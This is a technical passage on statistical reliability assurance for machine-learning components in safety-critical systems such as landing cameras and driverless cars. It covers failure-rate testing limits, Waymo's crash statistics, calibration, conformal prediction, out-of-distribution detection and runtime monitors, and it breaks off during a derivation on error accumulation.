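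### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. They considered a program that handles ten inputs a second and must have a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight. Its failure probability per input must be below $2.8\times10^{-15}$.

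One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Nobody could check that the trend continued that far.

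The argument has an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but a landing camera would not.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) accepts that quantifying reliability won't always be practical but shows that it is possible in at least one useful case. He argues that engineers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

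### Evidence from before the test

Hand-written flight software enters service without billions of test hours because engineers have other reasons to trust it. Suppose that, after reviewing the design and the code, they are 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour. After $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next hour is about

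$$\frac{0.01\,\lambda e^{-\lambda T}}{0.99+0.01\,e^{-\lambda T}}.$$

This is largest when $\lambda$ is about $1/T$, since a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already. The worst case is therefore about $0.0037/T$. A million hours without a failure gives $3.7\times10^{-9}$, whereas the rule of three alone gives a bound of $3\times10^{-6}$. The two figures have slightly different meanings, but the prior evidence makes a large difference.

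The weak point is the 99% prior, which no feasible test can confirm and which is hard to defend for learned models. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of neural networks are so easy to find that nobody can reasonably expect a network for a real task to be perfect. Perhaps the best exception is a network with a few inputs and a precise specification, because a proof over its whole operating range can justify a high prior.

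### Redundancy and correlated failures

Another reply to Butler and Finelli is that engineers can combine several imperfect systems. Suppose three programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about $3\times10^{-12}$ of inputs. At one input per second, the probability of this happening in an hour is about $10^{-8}$. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that this probability could be anywhere from 0 to about $10^{-2}$.

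Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At lower failure rates, a test may not reveal this problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably still show no joint failures.

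Learned models have good reasons to fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a network from a given training process fails on input $x$. Two separately trained networks both fail on a random input with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance in failure probability across inputs is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each of two networks fails on 0.1% of pictures. If all pictures are equally hard, both networks fail on one picture in a million. But if all the failures fall on a difficult 0.2% of pictures, where each network has an independent 50% chance of failing, both fail on one in 2,000, so adding the second network only halves the failure rate.

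Networks trained on similar pictures share gaps in their training data, and they often misclassify the same adversarial examples. A different kind of sensor is a better backup, because fog that hides a runway from two cameras doesn't block a radio beam.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that designers compensate for a weakly assured component by adding another, such as a simple guard that checks the system while it runs. If a model fails at $10^{-4}$ per hour and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the guard has any fault, the combined rate is at most about $10^{-7}$ per hour. This multiplication is valid even if the two fail on the same inputs, because it uses the probability that the guard has a fault, not how often it fails. However, the guard must be simple enough that it could be free of faults. A program can easily check that a commanded bank angle is within limits, whereas checking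 a position estimated from a picture requires another measurement.

### Simulating rare failures

Simulation provides more trials without danger. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic with the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 0.0042 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times its figure for an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. A crash rate this high is easy to measure, but measuring the rate of a one-in-a-billion event by plain simulation would still take billions of runs.

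Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then correcting for it. If conditions $x$ have probability density $P(x)$ in service and $Q(x)$ in the simulation, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\mathbf 1\{\text{failure at }x\}\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

Suppose gusts follow a standard normal distribution and a controller fails when a gust exceeds 6 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-9}$. Estimating this probability to within about 10% by plain sampling takes around 100 billion runs. If the engineer instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 6, about half the runs fail, and around 700 runs are enough.

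Multilevel splitting simulates many runs, keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, starts new runs from those and repeats. In the ideal case, nine stages of 1,000 runs each can estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a relative standard error of about 28%. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study that used this method to estimate how common adversarial examples are around a given input.

These methods can miss kinds of failure that the engineer didn't expect. If the controller also fails for gusts of more than 5 standard deviations in the opposite direction, the sampler centred on 6 will almost never draw one, and its estimate will be about 300 times too low. A neural network's failures may lie in many separate regions. The estimate also depends on $P$, the assumed frequency of each condition, and on the simulator's realism. Bensalem and colleagues warn that photo-realistic images are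 not necessarily realistic.

### What a fresh test set can show

Many components don't need a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, because the rest of the system can absorb their errors. For a model with a moderate error rate, a test set works well. Let $R$ be the true error rate and $\hat R$ the rate on $n$ independent test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a model chosen without looking at the test set,

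$$P(R\ge\hat R+t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 5% and $t$ to 0.01 gives $n=\ln(20)/(2\times0.01^2)$, or about 15,000. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so 15,000 examples are enough for a network of any size. If the model makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound of 0.02%.

Reusing the test set weakens this guarantee. If a developer tests $M$ models on the same examples and keeps the best, any of them might have scored well by chance, so the bound on the probability of being misled rises to $Me^{-2nt^2}$. With 1,000 models, restoring the original guarantee takes about 50,000 examples.

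Reusing a test set overstates accuracy more if the results influence the next model. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess between two classes at random, and each is tested on the same 15,000 examples. If we reverse the answers of those that score below 50% and then let all 1,000 vote, the combined classifier will score about 58% on that test set, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Choosing whether to reverse each classifier allows $2^{1000}$ possible combinations, and a bound that covers all of them allows a gap of 15 points between test accuracy and true accuracy. Developers who tune a model against the same test set for months do something similar, usually without meaning to.

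### Bounds from the training data

Training is an extreme case of data reuse, because it uses the same examples to measure the error of an enormous number of functions and to choose among them. A generalisation bound limits the generalisation gap for every function that training might choose. The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants to check their anticipated bounds against a test set.

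The oldest approach uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways but can't do the same for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For ReLU networks, $d$ is usually larger than the number of parameters. One form of the bound says that, with probability $1-\delta$,

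$$R-\hat R\le\sqrt{\frac{d\,\big(\ln(2n/d)+1\big)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is now the training error. With a VC dimension of one million and one million examples, the bound is about 1.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.01 would take some 135 billion examples, about nine million times as many as the fresh test set. The test set has to cover one function, while the VC bound has to cover every function in the family and every possible distribution of data.

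Compression bounds are tighter because they favour simple functions. Fix a coding scheme before seeing the data. If the trained model takes $b$ bits in this scheme, then with probability $1-\delta$,

$$R-\hat R\le\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a model with a million 32-bit parameters, a million examples give a bound above 3, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. If the developer can compress the model to 100,000 bits, the bound is 0.19. A bound of 0.01 with the same data would require a model of about 280 bits, or 35 bytes.

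PAC-Bayes bounds measure how much the data changed the model. The developer chooses a probability distribution over parameters before training, the prior $P$, and another one afterwards, $Q$. The bound covers a network drawn at random from $Q$, with $R$ and $\hat R$ averaged over those draws:

$$R-\hat R\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is zero if training changed nothing and grows as $Q$ moves away from $P$ or becomes narrower. With a million examples and a KL of 10,000, the bound is 0.07. A developer can use a wide $Q$ only if random changes to the parameters barely affect the training error, so this kind of bound is tighter for networks that are insensitive to such changes. The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the single network that training produced.

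A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees a better result than guessing. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to prove that a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups had an error rate of at most about 16%. Its test error was about 3%. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed an ImageNet classifier and proved that its error rate was at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Lotfi and colleagues extended non-vacuous bounds to pretrained language models in 2024, also using compressed models.

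These results help explain why large networks generalise at all, but they are a poor basis for a safety case. Testing a fixed network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would bound its error to within about half a percentage point, if nobody had used the pictures before. All these bounds also assume that the data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

### Waymo's crash record

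Driverless taxis are the best example of failure rates measured in service. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles. Its online report gives crash rates through June 2026 for five US metropolitan areas. The crash counts below are approximations calculated from these rates.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
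|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rates by where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The comparison includes every crash in which a vehicle was hit, whoever was at fault.

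Waymo calculates 95% intervals by treating crashes as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. For 182 crashes, this gives an interval of about 156 to 210. If we treat the human rate as exact, that corresponds to a reduction in injury crashes of between 79% and 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were only three.

Those intervals leave out uncertainty about the human rate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The choice of area can matter more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used 1.27. It included Oakland and other surrounding areas, covered earlier years and didn't correct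 for unreported injuries.

Teoh and colleagues read each Waymo crash report from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes involving cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but with only three crashes the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's own analysis, which covers five times the mileage, shows 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than for human drivers.

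The human drivers in both comparisons include drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show that Waymo's cars drive better than an alert person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. The empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries.

### Deaths and software updates

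Deaths are much rarer. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. They found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles. At the human rate, that distance would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too small to judge them. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones that it could confirm from police reports. If none of the three was fatal, the rule of three puts Waymo's fatal crash rate at no more than half the human rate. If all three were, the upper bound is about 30% above the human rate. Zipper (2026) called the overall question open in January, in *We Still Don't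 Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The evidence now strongly suggests that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these cities' streets, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo also has fewer fatal ones.

A software update weakens the evidence because a different version of the system drove the earlier miles. If none of those miles counted, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that the new version's rate of such crashes was below the human rate. It would need about 136 million miles without a death to show the same for fatal crashes, and it would probably release another version before driving that far.

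Waymo pools the miles of all its versions. The pooled data show how its service has affected road safety so far, but don't establish how the latest version behaves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. The current figure of 82% suggests that updates and expansion have not made the service much worse on average.

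To carry evidence over to a new version, an engineer can use the inequality

$$P(\text{new fails})\le P(\text{old fails})+P(\text{new fails where old does not}).$$

Replaying recorded trips through both versions can help estimate the last term, but showing that it is below $10^{-9}$ takes as much data as testing the new version from scratch. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change leaves most of the program untouched. They can rarely show this for a retrained network, because retraining can change every parameter. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release.

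### Low averages and rare conditions

An average failure rate combines the rates in different conditions. If condition $k$ occurs with probability $\pi_k$ and the model fails in it with probability $r_k$, then $p=\sum_k\pi_kr_k$. Suppose a landing model always fails when low sun reflects off a wet runway with fresh markings, which happens on one approach in a million, and never fails otherwise. Its average failure rate is one in a million, even though every crew that meets those conditions will get a wrong answer. A test of a million random approaches has a 37% chance of including none with those conditions, and so of missing the problem.

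Hardware faults usually appear in one aircraft at a time, but all aircraft running the same network share its weaknesses. If an airport repaints its runway in a way the network can't handle, every approach there that relies on the network can fail on the same day. The long-run average failure rate doesn't distinguish such a cluster from the same number of scattered failures, although a cluster is much harder for crews and controllers to manage.

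The remedy is to test each known condition separately. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in fog takes 3,000 fog approaches without a failure. If fog occurs on 1% of approaches, a random sample would need 300,000 approaches to include that many. Testing by condition misses only the conditions that nobody thought to list. Some gaps in the data are easy to see. Waymo's five areas have almost no snow, so even 271 million miles there provide hardly any evidence about driving in it.

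### Bensalem and colleagues' proposal

Bensalem and colleagues propose to build a statistical guarantee in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, to find which component errors are dangerous and what each component must achieve. They then analyse the learned component itself. The goal is a statement of the form

$$P(\mathrm{err}\le\varepsilon)>1-\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the error probability in service, $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it and $\delta$ is the chance that the data were misleading.

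The network isn't expected to achieve this alone, so the design adds a runtime monitor. The monitor groups past inputs, or the network's internal representations of them, into boxes. A positive box contains cases the network handled correctly, and a negative box contains cases it got wrong. In service, the system accepts the network's answer if the new input falls in a positive box and rejects it if the input falls in a negative one. A monitor that rejects everything would be safe but useless, so the design has to balance safety against availability.

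Engineers would then need one bound on the error rate within each box and another on how often future inputs fall outside the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. Part of that work is straightforward, because if the system accepts answers only in positive boxes, and the error rate in each is at most $\varepsilon$, the overall probability of accepting a wrong answer is also at most $\varepsilon$. Deciding what the vehicle should do after a rejection is harder, especially if rejections cluster in bad weather.

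The proposal still requires independent, correctly labelled data from the conditions of actual use for every box. By the rule of three, 300 examples in a box with no errors show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate there is at most 1%. To have 95% confidence that all of 1,000 boxes meet that limit, each box needs about 990 error-free examples. A limit of one in a million would require nearly 10 million per box. The examples must also not have been used to draw the boxes, since a developer who draws boxes around known successes and then counts them as evidence is reusing the test set.

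Using the model's error rate to assess the whole system also requires an assumption. Bensalem and colleagues consider one error rate for the whole model sufficient if perception errors are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. If they are related, engineers need a guarantee for each input. Heavy rain can blind a camera and lengthen a car's stopping distance at the same time, so a road vehicle will often need the stricter per-input guarantee.

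## Can a model tell when its answer is unreliable?

A runtime monitor needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones before anyone knows the truth. Classifiers already produce a candidate, because softmax turns their scores into numbers that look like probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for every value $p$, it is right on a fraction $p$ of the inputs for which it reports confidence $p$:

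$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p.$$

The National Academies apply the same idea to sets of answers. If a car's software gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of several places, such predictions must be correct 99% of the time.

A calibrated model can still be useless for a single decision. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated by reporting the same average rate for every input. Suppose a landing camera's estimate is good on 98% of approaches. A monitor that reports 98% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the crew no reason to treat any approach differently. Another monitor might report 100% on 90% of approaches and 80% on the rest. It is also calibrated, and all the bad estimates are among the approaches it rates at 80%.

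### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A single network can give a high-confidence answer for an input unlike any in its training data. An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, so disagreement suggests that the data were insufficient. Bayesian methods use a probability distribution over the parameters instead of one fitted set. Finding that distribution exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so engineers approximate it, for example by running the network several times with different random neurons switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

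*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, in which ensembles kept their calibration under distribution shift better than corrections applied after training. But the members of an ensemble, like redundant networks, can fail together, and an ensemble can still lose most of its calibration. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the best of the four methods tested was an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error was 0.007 on ordinary test pictures and 0.206 on severely corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 58%.

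Lehmann and colleagues found similar failures in satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. Then they added simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise to the test pictures. The average calibration error was about 0.04 on clean pictures. Under moderate cloud it was 0.40 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and 0.24 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

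Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number fitted on clean pictures, left those errors almost unchanged. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that becomes less certain away from its training data, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15%, and discarding the least confident tenth of the predictions no longer improved it. Retraining the encoders themselves might work better, but the team did not test that.

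### Conformal prediction with 99 examples

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out data and uses them to put a margin around each new answer. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. For a landing camera that estimates distance, with a target of 90%, it works like this:

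1. Train the network on one set of approaches, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take one picture from each of 99 other approaches. For each, compute a score, here the absolute error in metres.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil0.9\times(99+1)\rceil=90$, the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 120 m.
4. For every new picture, report the network's estimate plus or minus 120 m.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration approaches and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. This holds if all 100 are drawn independently from the same distribution, but not if the calibration data are 99 frames from one landing and the new frame comes from another.

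The proof of coverage starts by ranking all 100 scores, including the new one, from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The interval contains the true distance exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which means it is among the lowest 90 of the 100. The probability of that is 90%, and ties can only raise it. The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so it holds for a bad network too, although the interval will then be wide.

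The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new pictures. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if no scores are tied, the true coverage for a set of 99 scores follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give a coverage below 85%. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation is 0.3 points. The number of scores also limits how high the target can be. With 99 scores, any target above 99% gives an infinite interval, and a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 scores.

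Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. With the absolute error as the score, every picture gets the same margin. But Valentin and colleagues' network predicts a standard deviation for each runway corner, so an engineer could instead use each corner's error divided by that prediction. If the 90th smallest ratio were 2, a corner with a predicted standard deviation of 0.3 pixels would get a margin of 0.6 pixels, and one with 3 pixels would get 6. The coverage guarantee would be the same, but the crew could use the margins to see which estimates to doubt.

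### Average and conditional coverage

Suppose 5% of approaches face a low sun. If the intervals contain the truth on 94% of the other approaches and on only 14% of these, the average is

$$0.95\times0.94+0.05\times0.14=0.90.$$

The conformal guarantee holds on average, but a crew landing into the sun gets a wrong interval six times out of seven. The crew wants conditional coverage, meaning a 90% chance that the interval is right for the current camera image.

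*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier proof that no useful method can guarantee, for every possible distribution, that its prediction intervals will contain the true value at a chosen rate for each input. When inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

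The reason is that for any exact picture $x$ and any distance $y$, however absurd, there could be a slightly different world in which $x$ turns up with a tiny probability and its true distance is $y$. The calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, and so will the method's interval at $x$. If 90% coverage at $x$ is guaranteed in the altered world, the interval must therefore contain $y$ about 90% of the time in the real one too. This holds for every choice of $y$. An engineer can rule out such worlds by assuming that the right answer changes smoothly with the input, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

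A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of approaches, however the group is defined. A method with 99.5% average coverage achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most $0.5/5=10\%$ of it. But its intervals will usually be much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

An engineer can achieve coverage for groups named in advance by sorting the calibration approaches into those groups, such as clear, hazy and low-sun, and finding the 90th-smallest score in each. With 99 approaches per group, 20 groups require 1,980 approaches. In service, the system must also determine which group a picture belongs to, and judging haze may require another learned model. Coverage can still be poor for wet runways within the low-sun group, even if it holds for the group as a whole.

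### Shifts in the data

Exchangeability fails when conditions in service differ from those during calibration. Different kinds of distribution shift call for different remedies:

| Shift | What changes | Example for a landing camera |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The airline adds more flights at dusk |
| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | Closed runways become more common |
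| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input | A new lens makes runways look closer |
| Semantic shift | New kinds of object appear | A delivery drone hovers over the runway |

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for covariate shift. It weights each calibration score in proportion to how much more common its input is in service than in calibration. If dusk approaches made up 10% of the calibration data and make up 50% of approaches in service, each dusk score counts nine times as much as a daytime one. The method also gives the new picture a weight and treats its unknown score as infinitely large.

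Weighting can't make up for missing data. If dusk made up only 1% of approaches in calibration, a typical set of 99 would contain one dusk approach. A new dusk picture would then carry a third of the total weight, and the 90% interval would be infinite. If a condition never occurred in calibration, there are no scores for it to reweight.

The engineer must also know the ratio of the two frequencies for each input, which is easy to estimate for time of day but hard for whole pictures. Label shift has a similar remedy that uses the frequencies of the answers. Under concept drift, the ratio depends on inputs and answers together, and the engineer usually has no practical way to estimate it.

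Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, needs no such ratio. It adjusts its working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.001.

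The interval becomes infinite and cannot miss if $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, and it is empty and must miss if $\alpha_t$ rises above 1. So $\alpha_t$ stays close to the range from 0 to 1, and adding up the steps shows that the miss rate over $T$ predictions is within $91/T$ of 10%. After 10,000 predictions, the difference is less than one percentage point. This holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes.

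However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses can still cluster just after conditions change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is unknown. Both methods require the true answer after each prediction. An aircraft can check its landing camera's estimates against satellite navigation, but if the camera is the backup for satellite navigation, that check is unavailable when the aircraft depends on the camera.

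### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs that don't come from the distribution the model was developed for. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, treats this check as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee on new data. A detector typically gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The score is based on the network's confidence or on the distance between the network's internal values for the input and those for training examples.

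Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a detector of novel inputs can be learned from familiar examples alone. It is learnable if, given enough examples, an algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible error rate, whichever of the allowed distributions the familiar and novel inputs come from. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can do this in general. If familiar and novel inputs can overlap, learning fails. Even if they never overlap, fully connected networks can learn the task only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a small colour picture has $256^{150{,}528}$ possible values, so the exception is of no practical use.

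Suppose familiar inputs form a million small, equally common clusters, and novel inputs form another million. A thousand training examples cover at most a thousand of the familiar clusters. Nearly every input after deployment then comes from a cluster absent from the detector's training data, and those data don't show whether the cluster is familiar or novel.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that extra assumptions can make OOD detection learnable. One is that every novel input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar input. A detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example then never accepts a novel one, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. The paper also proves that detection is learnable if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and the probability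 density of either group varies smoothly enough.

The amount of data required can still be impractical. If inputs fill a box with sides of length 1, and $\tau$ is 0.1 in each direction, covering the box takes at least 25 examples with two inputs and almost 10 million with ten. Real pictures fill much less of the available space, which may be why detectors often work better in practice than the theory suggests.

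Detectors that read a network's internal numbers can also fail because, as the National Academies point out, networks learn to represent only the features their training task requires. If every training picture showed an open runway, the task did not require the network to represent the cross painted on a closed one. A closed runway may then produce almost the same internal numbers as an open one, and the detector will miss the difference.

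Lehmann and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Cloud, blur and noise changed the internal numbers of encoders pretrained on satellite imagery less than those of encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers' classifiers also made more than twice as many confident errors on pictures whose internal numbers had shifted a lot. The link is only a correlation. One encoder whose numbers changed little was also the least overconfident.

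### Detection figures from driving

Published scores can make a detector look more useful than it would be in service. One such score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had an AUROC of 0.92 when the novel inputs were pictures of house numbers. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, emphasizes that a deployed detector operates at a single threshold. Several of the detectors it tested raised many false alarms at that threshold even when their AUROC looked useful.

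Another common measure, FPR95, has two opposite meanings. *ALOOD* (2026), which detects unfamiliar objects in laser scans of roads, sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar objects and defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar objects that are also accepted. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets the threshold to detect 95% of anomalies and defines FPR95 as the share of normal cases wrongly flagged as anomalies. An engineer comparing two detectors has to check which definition each developer used.

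False alarms can outnumber real ones when unfamiliar objects are rare. The driving test in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) contains 206,339 detections of familiar objects from the driving data set BDD100K and 2,382 detections of unfamiliar ones from a collection of everyday photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar detections produces about 10,300 false alarms from the rest. Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar object, fewer than one alarm in five would be real. Unfamiliar objects are probably even rarer on most roads.

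The test also counts an object only if the network has drawn a box around it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) warns that neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows when a network misses an unknown object entirely. This may be the most dangerous failure for a car, because the planning software then treats the road as empty.

### False alarms and safe actions

An uncertainty signal improves safety only if the system has something safer to do when the signal appears. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead. The car can slow down and move closer until its camera has a better view, and give the object a wide margin if it might move. A false alarm then delays the car by only a few seconds. Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to understand the situation, and refusing to answer works only if the rest of the system can manage without the answer.

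For a landing aircraft, the safer action is usually a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Suppose the camera makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 1,000, and each uncaught error has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident. A sensitive monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of good approaches. A strict monitor catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 0.1%. The table shows what to expect over 100,000 approaches in two cases. In the first, a go-around has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in an accident. In the second, the chance is 1 in 100, perhaps because the aircraft is short of fuel and every nearby airport is in fog.

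| Monitor | Errors missed | False alarms | Accidents, safe go-around | Accidents, risky go-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive | 5 | 4,995 | 0.55 | 51 |
| Strict | 40 | 100 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The sensitive monitor prevents about 95% of the accidents when go-arounds are safe. When go-arounds are risky, it leads to five times as many accidents as having no monitor, and the strict monitor is best.

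Even if go-arounds were safe, the sensitive monitor would interrupt one landing in 20, and 98% of its alarms would be false, so crews might well start to ignore them. If they ignored half of its alarms at random, about 5.3 accidents would remain, more than if they always obeyed a strict monitor.

If the monitor reports a probability $q$ that the estimate is dangerously wrong, the crew should go around when $q/10$ exceeds the risk of the go-around. The threshold for $q$ is 1 in 10,000 when go-arounds are safe and 1 in 10 when they are risky. The monitor has to be calibrated near whichever threshold applies. By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 approaches rated at 1 in 10,000, with no dangerous errors among them, to confirm that the true error rate is no higher than the rating.

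## What happens when a model's output feeds back into its input?

A model used as a simulator takes each prediction as the starting point for the next. A model that controls an aircraft also affects its own later inputs, because its commands move the aircraft whose position the sensors measure. In both cases, an error at one step can affect every later step.

Suppose a learned simulator predicts a system's next state from its current one, with an error of at most 0.01 when the current state is exactly right. Let $e_t$ be the error after $t$ steps and $L$ the simulator's Lipschitz constant. An error of $e_t$ in the input can change the prediction by at most $Le_t$, and the simulator adds up to 0.01 of its own:

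$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+0.01.$$

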